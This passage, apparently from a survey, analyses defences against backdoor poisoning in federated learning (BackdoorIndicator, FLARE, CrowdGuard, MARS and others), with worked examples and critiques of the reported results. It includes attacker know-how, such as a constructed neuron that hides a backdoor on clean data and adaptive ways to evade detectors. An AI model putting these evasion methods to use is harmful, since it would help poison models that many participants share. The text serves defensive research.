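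The crafted inputs also revealed the attacker's target label. In one example, the malicious model gave that label an abnormally high probability on these inputs, while the honest models didn't.

These attacks were probably easier to detect than many others because a lone attacker multiplied its update by ten, and several attackers shared that factor between them. A network with such an exaggerated update is likely to behave unusually on many inputs. Kim and colleagues report no test in which the attacker sent an update of ordinary size. Their central assumption is that poisoning changes a model more profoundly than uneven data do, and they describe this as speculation.

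They say the server needs only the models' outputs, so the defence could work even if the weights are encrypted. But finding the right pixel changes normally requires the weights, because the server has to trace how each pixel affects each model's output. With outputs alone, it would have to estimate these effects by running the models many more times.

### A planted task

In *BackdoorIndicator*, Li and Dai (2024) start from a different observation about networks that learn two backdoors in succession. They first trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to assign a chosen label to cars in front of striped walls. After they stopped teaching it this backdoor, the backdoor soon faded under ordinary training, but it survived if they taught the network a second backdoor with the same target label and a pixel pattern as its trigger.

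Their explanation is that trigger inputs are "out-of-distribution" for the target label, meaning they don't resemble its ordinary examples. A backdoor teaches the network to connect such inputs with the label. Ordinary training erases this connection, but another backdoor with the same target can maintain it. Li and Dai have not proved this theoretically, and note that it may not hold for every pair of backdoors.

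The server can use this effect by planting a harmless backdoor of its own:

1. It collects pictures that don't belong to any of the main task's labels. For CIFAR-10, it can take them from CIFAR-100, a dataset with different kinds of object.
2. It gives each picture a random label from the main task. A picture of a chair might get the label "bird".
3. At the start of each round, it trains the global model on these pictures and sends the result to the clients.
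4. When the local models come back, it measures their accuracy on the planted pictures, separately for each label.
5. It rejects a model if its highest accuracy for any label reaches a threshold, which is 95% for CIFAR-10. It treats that label as the attacker's probable target.

In step 3, the server minimises this loss:

loss = error on the planted pictures + λ × (squared distance from the original global model)

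The second term keeps the network close to the original to preserve its accuracy on the main task. In one set of tests, main-task accuracy was 76.1% with λ at zero and 84.8% at the default value of 0.1.

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using running averages from recent training data. The planted pictures shift these averages, so the server restores the original averages before it sends the model out, and puts the planted task's averages back before it tests the returned models. When the server did not restore the original averages, planting random noise reduced main-task accuracy from 85.2% to 69.6%.

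The next table shows how the test works with three labels. The numbers are invented.

| Client's data | "Car" accuracy | "Dog" accuracy | "Bird" accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied photos | 35% | 45% | 20% | Accept |
| Backdoor with target "bird" | 25% | 40% | 99% | Reject |
| Honest photos, mostly dogs | 10% | 97% | 5% | Reject |

The last client is honest. Training on many dog photos raises the probability of "dog" on unfamiliar inputs, as it does with DDifs. If the network labels nearly every unfamiliar picture "dog", it will get almost all the planted "dog" pictures right, even if it has forgotten the planted task. Step 4 doesn't check how many of the other pictures the network labels "dog". *Coward* identifies this tendency to favour arbitrary labels as a weakness of BackdoorIndicator.

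### Results for the planted task

Li and Dai tested their method mainly on CIFAR-10, with very uneven data and ten of 100 clients taking part in each round. One malicious client took part in each of 250 consecutive rounds. They tested 48 combinations of backdoor type, attacker's training method and the round in which the attack began.

In the best case, the server rejected 99.2% of the malicious models and 15.0% of the honest ones, and the final attack success rate was 15.5%. Each round had nine honest models, so more than half of the rejected models were honest. The next-best filter in that test was FoolsGold, which gives less weight to updates that resemble one another. It rejected 71.2% of the malicious models and 51.7% of the honest ones. DeepSight rejected 6.0% of the malicious models.

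Across all 48 cases, the true positive rate ranged from 16.8% to 99.2%, the false positive rate from 15.0% to 41.4%, and the attack success rate from 0% to 34.2%. BackdoorIndicator had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared, with three exceptions in the paper's results, although the paper says there were none. All three were attacks that began early, at round 400. Honest updates are larger at that stage and more likely to conflict with a backdoor, which slows the attack with or without a defence.

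A high detection rate also doesn't guarantee safety. On more even data, one attacker reached a success rate of 56.2% even though the server rejected 89.6% of the malicious models, and the basic method has no clipping to limit the damage from those it accepts. When Li and Dai tested an attacker who adapted to the defence, the server caught only about 53% of the malicious models, and the attack success rate was about 39%. Adding clipping raised detection to about 75% and reduced the success rate to about 10%.

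The false alarms seem to depend partly on uneven data. Averaged over four versions of the attack, the false positive rate was 19% with the most uneven data, 16% with moderately uneven data and 14% with the most even data. This fits the dog-photo example, although many false alarms remained when the data were more alike.

The planted pictures can come from almost anywhere, but the choice affects how many honest models the server rejects.

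| Planted pictures | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 800 from CIFAR-100 | 95.6% | 22.4% |
| 800 handwritten characters | 93.0% | 32.3% |
| 800 images of random noise | 90.0% | 41.3% |
| 100 from CIFAR-100 | 96.6% | 53.2% |

With 100 pictures and ten labels, each label has only about ten pictures. This makes it much easier for a returned model to reach the threshold by chance, especially because the server uses the model's best result for any label. Using 200 pictures lowered the false positive rate to 23.5%.

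### Outputs and weights under replicated training

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) compares output and weight distances more directly, in a different setting. A customer pays a cloud provider to train a network. The provider might add a backdoor, so the customer has several providers repeat a short part of the training from the same starting weights, with the same data and instructions. Honest results should then differ only because of randomness, such as the order of the examples, whereas in federated learning each client has different private data.

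The customer measures the distance between every pair of returned models. Eight honest providers form 28 pairs, whose distances should be very similar. The customer looks for the 28 distances with the least variation, then uses a statistical test to decide whether each provider's distances to the others fit that group. This assumes that the malicious providers don't cooperate and that each uses a different backdoor.

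Jia and colleagues compared five ways to measure the distance:

- the angle between the two models' lists of weights;
- the same angle after rearranging one network's neurons to match the other's;
- the angle between their outputs on clean test data, before softmax;
- centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the values in a chosen layer;
- Zest, which compares how the models respond when parts of a picture are hidden.

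In Zest, the customer hides different parts of a reference picture and records each network's predictions. A simple linear model then estimates how much each part contributes to those predictions. The distance between two networks is the distance between their estimates over all the reference pictures.

All five measurements separated the honest pairs in a standard test with 16 providers, half of them malicious. But under some training conditions, the weight distances between honest and malicious models overlapped with those between honest models. Two networks can have very similar weights and still behave differently on certain inputs. Rearranging the neurons made almost no difference, because the models started from the same weights and were already well aligned.

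Adaptive attackers could exploit this weakness in the weight distances. Attackers who targeted Zest instead moved their models closer to the honest ones, but a gap remained even when they knew the reference pictures. Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary output distance would be easier to fool than Zest, because an attacker would have to imitate honest behaviour only on the reference pictures and not on all their partly hidden versions. They didn't find an adaptive attack to test CKA with.

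With Zest, the method classified 239 of 240 providers correctly across 15 runs, or 99.6%. Its one error was rejecting an honest provider. This is strong evidence that outputs can reveal differences that weight distances miss, but weak evidence about detection rates in federated learning. When Jia and colleagues made the training steps ten times larger, even honest models varied so much that the method could no longer find the honest group. In federated learning, uneven data can cause similar variation between honest clients in every round.

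Repeating the training also takes a lot of extra computation. In the main setup, 15 extra providers each repeat one of the 45 parts of a training run, which adds a third to the total number of training steps. A federated server couldn't use this method because it would have to give one client's private data to other clients.

### Data, cost and assumptions

The table compares the three methods designed for federated learning. The amounts of work are for ten submitted image classifiers and the settings described above.

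| | DDifs | Differential testing | Planted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the server needs | None; it generates random inputs | A few labelled pictures from the main task, usually 20 | A few hundred unrelated pictures |
| Work in each round | 600,000 runs of the local models | 4,000 runs, each with a calculation of how to change the pixels | 200 training steps, then 8,000 runs of the local models |
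| Assumption about backdoors | A backdoor raises its target label's probability on unrelated inputs | A backdoor changes outputs more than uneven data do, and most clients are honest | Learning a backdoor preserves the planted task, while honest training erases it |

DDifs need the least data but the most runs. In DeepSight's text-prediction test with 100 models, they took 5.7 of the whole defence's roughly six minutes. Rieger and colleagues ran the 300 calculations one after another, but a server with enough hardware could run them all at once, because each combination of a model and a set of random inputs is independent.

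The planted task could need less compute than the table indicates, because 10 training steps worked about as well as 200 in one of Li and Dai's tests. But it is the only one of the three methods that changes the network sent to clients, so a badly chosen setting can harm performance on the main task.

BackdoorIndicator also doesn't need an honest majority, because the server compares each model with a fixed threshold instead of with the other models. When 60% of the submitted models were malicious, it caught 93.8% of the malicious models and rejected 19.4% of the honest ones. Differential testing flags the smaller group as suspicious, which in such a round would be the honest clients.

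Only DDifs have been part of a defence tested on text and network traffic as well as images. Kim and colleagues' method would need changes to work on text, because a server can't alter a word gradually as it can a pixel. The planted task would need text that doesn't belong to the main task, and such text is hard to define when the network has to predict the next word in any sentence.

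## Comparing the outputs of hidden layers on real data

An attacker wants a backdoored model to classify ordinary pictures correctly, so its final predictions on them may look normal. The outputs of its hidden layers, which come before the last layer, may still differ from a clean model's, because many different hidden values can lead to the same label. Two defences therefore compare these outputs. *FLARE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) gives the server a few clean pictures to run through the models. CrowdGuard (Rieger and colleagues) instead sends the local models to the clients, which run them on their own private data.

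### Does a backdoor have to change the hidden layers?

Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker may be able to keep the predicted labels the same on ordinary data, but the attack will still change how at least some hidden neurons behave. A network uses the same weights for every input, so if training makes a car in front of a striped wall produce hidden values typical of a bird, the same neurons will probably also respond a little differently to cars without stripes behind them. Later layers may cancel most of this change, so the label stays the same.

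For pictures with the trigger, mathematics supports the argument. Wang and colleagues prove that similar values in the layer before the last lead to similar predictions:

|q₁ − q₂| ≤ |Ω| × |r₁ − r₂|

Here r₁ and r₂ are two lists of values from that layer, q₁ and q₂ are the resulting lists of probabilities, and |Ω| measures the size of the output layer's weights. If a clean model is certain that a picture shows a car and a backdoored model is certain that it shows a bird, their lists of probabilities are about 1.41 apart. If |Ω| is 5 and the two output layers are nearly identical, the hidden values must be at least 0.28 apart.

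But the server has no pictures with the trigger. On ordinary pictures the two models make similar predictions, so their hidden values could be identical without violating the inequality.

An attacker can in principle add a backdoor without changing any neuron's output on ordinary data. In many networks, a hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose one such neuron outputs zero for every ordinary picture. The attacker gives it weights that make the sum at most 3 for ordinary pictures and 5 for pictures with the trigger, and sets the bias to −4. The neuron still outputs 0 for ordinary pictures, but it now outputs 1 for pictures with the trigger. The attacker then sets a large weight from this neuron to the "bird" output, so that the network classifies pictures with the trigger as birds.

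Such a backdoor would still have to survive averaging, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce it. But an attacker who controls the final weights doesn't have to rely on training. The argument for inspecting hidden layers therefore depends on which backdoors attackers produce in practice, and only experiments can test it.

The choice of layers to inspect also matters. According to Abacha and colleagues, it is well documented that backdoor attacks concentrate their changes in a few layers. A defence that inspects only one layer may miss these changes, while one that combines all layers may dilute them. Rieger and colleagues object that an attacker could evade FLARE by keeping the inspected layer's outputs normal and hiding the backdoor elsewhere.

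### How FLARE turns distances into trust scores

FLARE reads the layer before the last. The server holds ten clean pictures, all with the same label, which Wang and colleagues suggest it could get from a trusted client. It also trains the first global model on these pictures, so that honest models are more likely to respond to them in the same way. In each round, it then follows these steps:

1. It runs every local model on the ten pictures and records the values from the layer before the last. If the layer has 128 neurons, each model gets ten lists of 128 values.
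2. It measures the distance between the two sets of lists for every pair of models.
3. For each model, it selects the nearest half of the models.
4. It counts how often each model was among the others' nearest.
5. It converts these counts into trust scores, and uses the scores as weights when it combines the updates.

The distance in step 2 is the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard way to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. It starts from a similarity that is 1 for two identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

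distance = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the average similarity is 0.96 within each set and 0.95 between them, the distance is 0.96 + 0.96 − 1.90 = 0.02. If the similarity between the sets is instead 0.40, the distance is 1.12. Wang and colleagues chose this measure because it doesn't require knowing the form of the distribution, which would be hard to estimate from ten examples.

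The method counts neighbours instead of averaging distances because malicious clients can cooperate. If they submitted several nearly identical models, the tiny distances between those models would lower their averages. With counts, malicious models can only raise one another's counts, and honest models get higher counts as long as they are in the majority.

If cᵢ is the count for model i, its trust score is:

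Sᵢ = exp(cᵢ) / [exp(c₁) + exp(c₂) + … + exp(cₙ)]

Each additional choice multiplies a model's weight by about 2.7. The next table shows the effect for ten models with invented counts.

| Times chosen | Models | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 honest | 77.4% |
| 7 | 1 honest | 10.5% |
| 6 | 2 honest | 3.9% |
| 5 | 2 honest | 1.4% |
| 4 | 3 honest | 0.5% |
| 0 | 1 malicious | 0.01% |

The malicious update has almost no influence, but most of the honest ones have almost none either. One client supplies more than three quarters of the new global update. FLARE never formally rejects a model, but with these settings it can behave much like Krum, which keeps a single update. An honest client with unusual data could lose nearly all its influence. The formula has an optional temperature setting that can make the weights more even, but Wang and colleagues left it at 1.

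### What FLARE achieved

In the main backdoor tests, one of ten clients was malicious, the clients had similar data, and training lasted 20 rounds. The attacker trained with a penalty that kept its weights close to those of honest clients. One version of the attack targeted Krum, and another targeted a defence that takes the median of each weight. The three datasets were Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photos), and microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue. The table gives the attack success rates. FLTrust, one of the other defences, compares the direction of each update with that of an update the server trains itself.

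| Dataset and target of the attack | Plain averaging | Krum | Median | FLTrust | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, Krum | 8.3% | 98.3% | 45.0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Clothing, median | 58.3% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 26.7% | 100% | 53.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, median | 56.7% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 20.3% | 0% |
| Tissue, Krum | 41.6% | 86.7% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Tissue, median | 91.7% | 51.6% | 78.3% | 7.2% | 0% |

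Almost all of these rates are multiples of 1/60, so each probably comes from about 60 trials. If so, a row with a zero could still have a true rate of a few per cent, although six zeros together are stronger evidence.

Without an attack, FLARE reduced main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 69.6% with plain averaging to 67.0%. Its very unequal weights are a likely cause, since they discard most of what honest clients learned. Wang and colleagues suggest that FLARE loses accuracy under attack because it discards the useful part of malicious updates, but that can't explain a loss without an attack.

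On uneven clothing data, the attack success rate rose to 1.6% in one attack and 5.0% in the other. This was a mild test because every client held at least eight of the ten labels, according to an extended version of the paper that Wang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. They don't test clients with one or two labels, whose models would probably differ much more in the second-to-last layer.

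FLARE also became less effective when about 30% of the clients were malicious, although the neighbour counts should work with up to half of the clients malicious. The extended paper attributes this to the server choosing clients at random. If 15 of 50 clients are malicious and the server picks ten for each round, malicious clients will be the majority in about 3% of rounds, and the chance of this happening at least once in 20 rounds is about 46%.

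In another test, the attacker knew the defence and trained its model to produce hidden values close to the honest average. FLARE gave the malicious model a below-average trust score in 18 of 20 rounds. In the other two, the attack failed anyway. This fits the idea that a model can't both avoid detection and carry a strong backdoor. But the attacker imitated only the average values for each label, while FLARE compares whole sets of values and then counts neighbours. An attacker who trained directly against these measurements might do better.

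The extended paper adds two other kinds of network. One predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its backdoor worked in 12 of 20 rounds without a defence and in none with FLARE. The other network finds vehicles in pictures. Three of ten clients trained it to report civilian cars marked with a row of white crosses as military ones. This network lacks the usual second-to-last layer, so the server compared the outputs of an earlier layer on five pictures of tanks. In the four published examples, the network mislabelled every car without FLARE and none with it. This suggests that other deep layers can also reveal a backdoor, but four pictures are little evidence.

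*Fed-LSAE* also uses the outputs of the second-to-last layer, in networks that detect cyber threats. It adds an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore data, to help exclude malicious clients.

### How CrowdGuard builds its inspection matrix

In CrowdGuard, the server doesn't need clean data. It sends all the local models to every client in the round. Each client compares them on its own data and votes on which to accept. The clients don't need examples of the trigger.

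Each client measures both Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance between two lists of values, and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0, but their Euclidean distance is 5. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have the same magnitude but different directions, and their cosine distance is 0.04. An attacker who changes only the magnitude or only the direction of a layer's output should therefore still affect at least one of the measurements.

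For each kind of distance, the client builds a matrix in five steps:

1. For each picture, layer and local model, it measures the distance between the local model's output and the global model's output.
2. It divides each distance by the corresponding distance for its own local model.
3. It subtracts 1 from the ratio and squares the result, but keeps the sign.
4. It averages these values over all its pictures with the same label.
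5. It puts the averages for all labels side by side, so that each model has one row.

The second step uses the client's own model as a reference, because a client can assume its own model isn't poisoned. A ratio of 1 means that a layer's output changed as much in another model as it did in the client's own. The third step makes small differences from 1 smaller and large ones larger. For example, a ratio of 1.1 becomes 0.01, and a ratio of 2.5 becomes 2.25.

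Suppose a client has one picture of a dog and one of a car, and each network has one hidden layer and an output layer. The next table shows the first three steps for the dog, with invented distances.

| Model | Hidden: distance | Hidden: ratio | Hidden: scaled | Output: distance | Output: ratio | Output: scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0 |
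| Honest B | 0.22 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| Honest C | 0.18 | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | −0.01 |
| Malicious D | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.04 |

With only one picture per label, the fourth step changes nothing. After the client repeats the calculation for the car and joins the results, the matrix might look like this:

| Model | Dog, hidden | Dog, output | Car, hidden | Car, output |
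|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Honest C | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Malicious D | 2.25 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 0.01 |

Model D stands out in the hidden layer but hardly at all in the output layer. The network in the CIFAR-10 tests has six layer outputs, so a client with pictures of all ten labels gets a matrix with 60 columns. Rieger and colleagues keep the labels separate because pictures with the same label pass through the network in a similar way. Averaging over all labels would hide differences that affect only some labels.

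Distances can't be negative, so the scaled values in the matrix can't fall below −1, but they have no upper limit. The matrix is therefore much more sensitive to models that changed more than the client's own than to models that changed less. A very small distance in the client's own model would also make all the other ratios large and unstable, much as very small probabilities do with DDifs.

### Significance tests and repeated removal

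The client then uses principal component analysis to reduce each row to a single number. In the example, the three honest models' numbers are within 0.07 of one another, and the malicious model's is about 3 away from them. In the published tests, the single number captured at least 65% of the variation between models, and usually more than 80%.

Since most models are honest, the client assumes that the median value belongs to an honest model. If all the models are honest, the values above the median should be spread out in much the same way as those below it. The client measures how far each value is from the median and compares the two sides with three statistical tests:

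- a t-test, which compares their averages;
- Levene's test, which compares how widely they vary;
- the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares their whole distributions.

Suppose that 11 of 20 models are honest and the nine malicious ones have the highest values. The lower half then contains ten honest models close to the median, while the upper half contains one honest model and nine malicious ones far from the median, so the two halves clearly differ. A single malicious model might not change these statistics enough to be detected, so the client also looks for outliers, using the limits of a boxplot and a limit of three standard deviations from the mean.

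If any of the five checks finds a difference, the client splits the models into two clusters and removes the smaller one. It repeats the analysis on the remaining models until the checks find no more differences or it has removed nearly half of the models. Repeating the analysis matters if attackers use different backdoors, because the most conspicuous group can hide the others at first. In one published example with 20 models, only honest models were left after two removals.

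Running this many checks will sometimes raise false alarms. With normally distributed values, the usual boxplot limits mark about 0.7% of points as outliers. At that rate, about 13% of rounds with 20 honest models would contain at least one outlier. The three statistical tests use a significance level of 0.01, which is stricter than the common 0.05. This lowers the risk of false alarms but makes it easier to miss a faint backdoor. The paper describes the effect of this setting backwards.

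### Combining votes when some clients lie

Each client sends the server a list with one vote for each model. Malicious clients can vote to accept one another's models or to reject those of honest clients, and honest clients can make mistakes. The server therefore first divides the lists into two clusters and keeps the larger, which should come mostly from honest clients. It then adopts the most common list in that cluster as its decision.

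A simple majority vote on each model would be more fragile than the two-stage method. Suppose there are 11 honest and nine malicious clients, all the malicious clients vote to accept everything, and one honest client overlooks one poisoned model. The vote on that model is tied at ten to ten, so no majority rejects it. Rieger and colleagues tested this case, and the majority vote detected eight of the nine malicious models. When honest clients made two such mistakes, it detected seven. The two-stage method detected all nine in both cases.

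It also worked when some malicious clients voted to accept every model and others to reject every model. In that case, the first stage alone missed all the poisoned models. The second stage alone failed in two other cases, in which honest clients made two errors.

### What CrowdGuard achieved

In the standard test, nine of 20 clients were malicious. Each client had 2,560 images from CIFAR-10, and the malicious clients poisoned 10% of theirs. They also trained their models to stay close to the global model. The table shows the results for one round in which the clients' data was largely or entirely separated by label.

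| Defence | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy | Malicious models rejected | Honest models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 0% | 62.0% | – | – |
| None | 80.0% | 61.5% | – | – |
| Median of each weight | 0% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% | 88.9% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 10.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% | 100% | 0% |

The median and FoolsGold stopped the backdoor only by leaving the network with an accuracy of 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten labels.

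CrowdGuard had true positive and true negative rates of 100% in almost every other test as well. Rieger and colleagues changed one setting at a time:

- The data ranged from evenly mixed to completely separate, and some tests used the handwritten digits of MNIST instead of CIFAR-10.
- The share of malicious clients ranged from 5% to 45% with 20 clients, and reached 49% with 100 clients.
- The poisoned data rate ranged from 10% to 90%.
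- The triggers included pixel patterns and striped walls, and in some tests the attackers planted two backdoors at once.

In the hardest case for uneven data, each of ten clients held pictures of a different label, and four clients were malicious. CrowdGuard correctly separated the malicious clients from the honest ones, whereas DeepSight's filter had accepted every poisoned model in a similar test. CrowdGuard also accepted all the models in a test with 20 honest clients, 40% of whom had mostly the same kind of picture.

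The one exception was a round that started from an untrained network. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the table of results indicates that it rejected them all. The attack success rate was 0% either way, and CrowdGuard made no errors from the next round on.

These are strong results, but they cover only small images with ten labels. Every malicious model also had a local attack success rate of 100%, so the tests provide little evidence about weaker backdoors that many clients submit together.

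The tests also don't show how much of CrowdGuard's success comes from the hidden layers. Rieger and colleagues compared it with BaFFLe, in which clients check only the final predictions of the combined model. The attack success rate was 80% with BaFFLe and 0% with CrowdGuard. But CrowdGuard also inspects each model separately and uses different statistics. A version of CrowdGuard that read only the output layer would have been a better comparison.

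They tested two kinds of adaptive attacker. One kept its weights close to the global model's. The other first trained an honest model and then imitated its hidden-layer outputs. The second attacker was easier to detect, probably because it could match those outputs only on its own data. Comparing outputs on the honest clients' pictures has an advantage because the attacker doesn't know which pictures they will use, whereas it might be able to guess or obtain a small, fixed set on a server.

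### The price of using real data

In tests, FLARE worked with as few as seven pictures, and checking ten models took 3.2 seconds. But someone has to supply pictures that are clean and relevant to the task. Wang and colleagues propose looking for similar public pictures. Suitable public data may be easy to find for clothes but hard to find for medical images or private messages.

CrowdGuard avoids this problem, but it sends local models to clients, and a local model can reveal information about its training data. Rieger and colleagues therefore run the checks in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read. Before the server sends any models, it remotely verifies that the client's protected area runs the correct program. The clients verify the server's program in the same way.

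This hardware keeps the models confidential, but a malicious client can still run the correct program on false data and so produce almost any vote it chooses. The design also assumes that the hardware is secure, although researchers have extracted data and keys from such systems. Rieger and colleagues leave these attacks out of their analysis.

Checking 20 models inside the protected hardware took 29.5 seconds on average, although another passage in the paper gives 25.5 seconds. Without the protection, it took 18.1 seconds on the same kind of processor and 12.8 seconds with a graphics card. Most of the time went into running the networks. The extra work is modest for a few hospitals that train large models together, but every client has to receive and check every model. With 100 clients, each would need about two and a half minutes to check 100 models at the same speed, and together they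 would carry out 10,000 checks.

The server could ask only some clients to vote, such as those with suitable hardware, but it would then lose the guarantee of an honest majority. If 45% of 1,000 clients are malicious and the server picks 50 at random, malicious clients will be the majority nearly one time in five. If 25% are malicious, the chance is well below one in 10,000.

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) deals with dishonest checkers differently. In its system, ARGUS, participants exchange models directly with their neighbours, without a central server. Each participant uses its own data to search for a small pattern that makes a neighbour's model give a particular label, rather than to compare hidden layers. If it finds one, it asks that neighbour's other neighbours what they found, and rejects the model only if enough of them report a similar pattern.

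Participants should find similar patterns if a backdoor is real, but different ones if uneven data has caused a false alarm. In tests on three image datasets, ARGUS reduced attack success rates from over 70% to below 7%. A dishonest checker can still protect an accomplice by reporting nothing, so every participant needs enough honest neighbours. But to get an honest model rejected, the checker has to submit a pattern that resembles what others found, whereas in CrowdGuard it only has to vote against the model.

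## Estimating how strongly single neurons could respond to a trigger

FLARE and CrowdGuard look for signs of a backdoor in how hidden layers respond to ordinary pictures, where those signs may be faint. A neuron that takes part in a backdoor should respond much more strongly to the trigger than to ordinary pictures. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a model's weights how strongly each neuron could respond to a change in its input. The server can do this without any data and without running the models.

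### The ideal measurement

The method starts from a measurement that the server can't make. Someone who knew the trigger could run a model on ordinary pictures, add the trigger to each one, and record how much a neuron's value changes. Wan and colleagues call the average change the neuron's backdoor energy:

backdoor energy = average of |value without the trigger − value with the trigger|

Suppose a neuron's value rises from 0.2 to 3.1 on one picture and from 0.5 to 3.0 on another. The changes are 2.9 and 2.5, so its backdoor energy is 2.7. A neuron with changes of 0.1 and 0.3 has a backdoor energy of 0.2 and probably plays little part in the backdoor. Backdoor energy is unrelated to DeepSight's update energy, which measures how much an output neuron's weights changed during training.

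Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) had already used the same measurement in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. They planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that, in some layers, a few neurons responded to the trigger far more than the rest.

A federated server has neither the clients' pictures nor the trigger, so Wan and colleagues look for an upper limit on the backdoor energy that the server can calculate from the weights. They reject the alternative of collecting substitute pictures and searching for a pattern that makes a model give a particular label, because the substitutes may differ from the clients' data and the search may not recover a complex trigger. The server would also have to repeat the search for every label, and ImageNet, a large collection of photos, has 1,000 labels.

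### From the trigger to the Lipschitz constant

The limit depends on a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 5, an input change of length 1 changes the output by at most 5.

For a neuron that computes a weighted sum, the constant is the Euclidean length of its weight vector. A neuron with the weights 3 and 4 has a constant of √(9 + 16) = 5. If its two inputs change by 0.6 and 0.8, a change of length 1, its value changes by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If they change by 0.8 and −0.6, also a change of length 1, its value changes by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The constant therefore describes the worst case, and the response to a particular trigger may be much weaker.

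When one function follows another, the product of their Lipschitz constants is an upper limit on the constant of the combination, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. If the first layer can at most double a change and a neuron in the second layer can magnify it at most five times, the neuron's value changes by at most ten times the change in the picture. The common step that replaces negative values with zero has a constant of 1, so it doesn't raise the limit.

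Wan and colleagues apply this rule from layer to layer and obtain:

backdoor energy ≤ (the neuron's own constant) × (the product of the earlier layers' constants) × (the average size of the trigger)

The size of the trigger is the length of the change it makes to a picture. The server doesn't know this size, but all neurons in the same layer of a model share it, along with the product of the earlier layers' constants. Wan and colleagues therefore drop both factors and score each neuron by its own constant alone.

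A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights across the whole picture, and each set counts as one neuron. The server arranges each set in a matrix and calculates the largest factor by which the matrix can increase a vector's length. This factor only approximates the true constant. For batch normalisation, the server uses the factor by which the layer rescales each neuron's values.

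### What the shorter score leaves out

The dropped factors cancel if the server compares neurons within one layer of one model. Zheng and colleagues do this for each layer of a suspicious network and remove the neurons whose constants are far above the layer's average. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8% and reduced main-task accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that high constants can identify the neurons that carry a backdoor within a network.

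MARS uses the scores to compare different models, which is a problem because their earlier layers can have different constants even when the models behave identically. For example, someone could double all the weights and biases in a network's first layer and halve the weights that the second layer applies to its output. If the first layer only replaces negative values with zero after applying its weights and biases, the network still gives the same output for every picture.

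| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Constant of the first layer | 2 | 4 |
| Constant of a neuron in the second layer | 3 | 1.5 |
| Product of the two | 6 | 6 |
| The second-layer neuron's score in MARS | 3 | 1.5 |

The full product is the same for both networks, as it should be, but the shorter score falls by half. The shorter score therefore depends partly on how a network divides its sensitivity between layers.

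This may matter little among honest clients. Their local models start from the same global model and train only briefly, so the constants of their earlier layers are probably similar. But Wan and colleagues don't report how much the dropped product varies between models, and a malicious client can choose its weights freely. The product also differs between layers of the same model, yet MARS later puts scores from all layers into one list.

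Even the full product can be far above a neuron's real response. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this kind of upper bound potentially "overly conservative". *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) pairs it with a lower bound measured on real data, but a federated server doesn't have such data.

Wan and colleagues argue that the upper limit "reasonably reflects" how backdoor energy is distributed, but they don't prove it. The main evidence is a correlation that Zheng and colleagues observed between a similar limit and neurons' actual responses to a trigger. Wan and colleagues present their theorem as a mathematical guarantee that the earlier work lacked, but it covers only the full product. With a trigger of size 1, the second-layer neuron in the original network could respond by up to 6, although its score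 is 3.

### How the score differs from a distance between weights

Like Krum, MARS calculates its scores from weights alone, but it doesn't measure how far the weights have moved. The next table shows a two-weight neuron in the global model and in two local models.

| | Global model | Local model A | Local model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 3.6 and 4.8 |
| Distance from the global model | 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
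| Lipschitz constant | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The neuron in model A changed more when measured by distance, but its greatest possible response is the same as before, while the neuron in model B can now respond 20% more strongly. The constant describes how strongly a neuron can respond to an input, and the server can calculate it without knowing the global model.

The length of a list of weights can't change by more than the distance the weights move, so an attacker whose model stays very close to the global model also has MARS scores close to the global model's. MARS can detect such an attacker only if the small changes make the most sensitive neurons more sensitive.

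### Selecting neurons and comparing models

Wan and colleagues expect a backdoor to involve only a few neurons, because it acts as a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's label. For each local model, the server therefore keeps the highest 5% of the scores in each layer and joins them into one list. A layer with 200 neurons contributes ten scores.

The choice of 5% is not critical. In a test on CIFAR-10, the server detected every malicious model and rejected no honest ones when it kept between 1% and 10% of the scores. When it kept all of them, it caught 77.4% of the malicious models.

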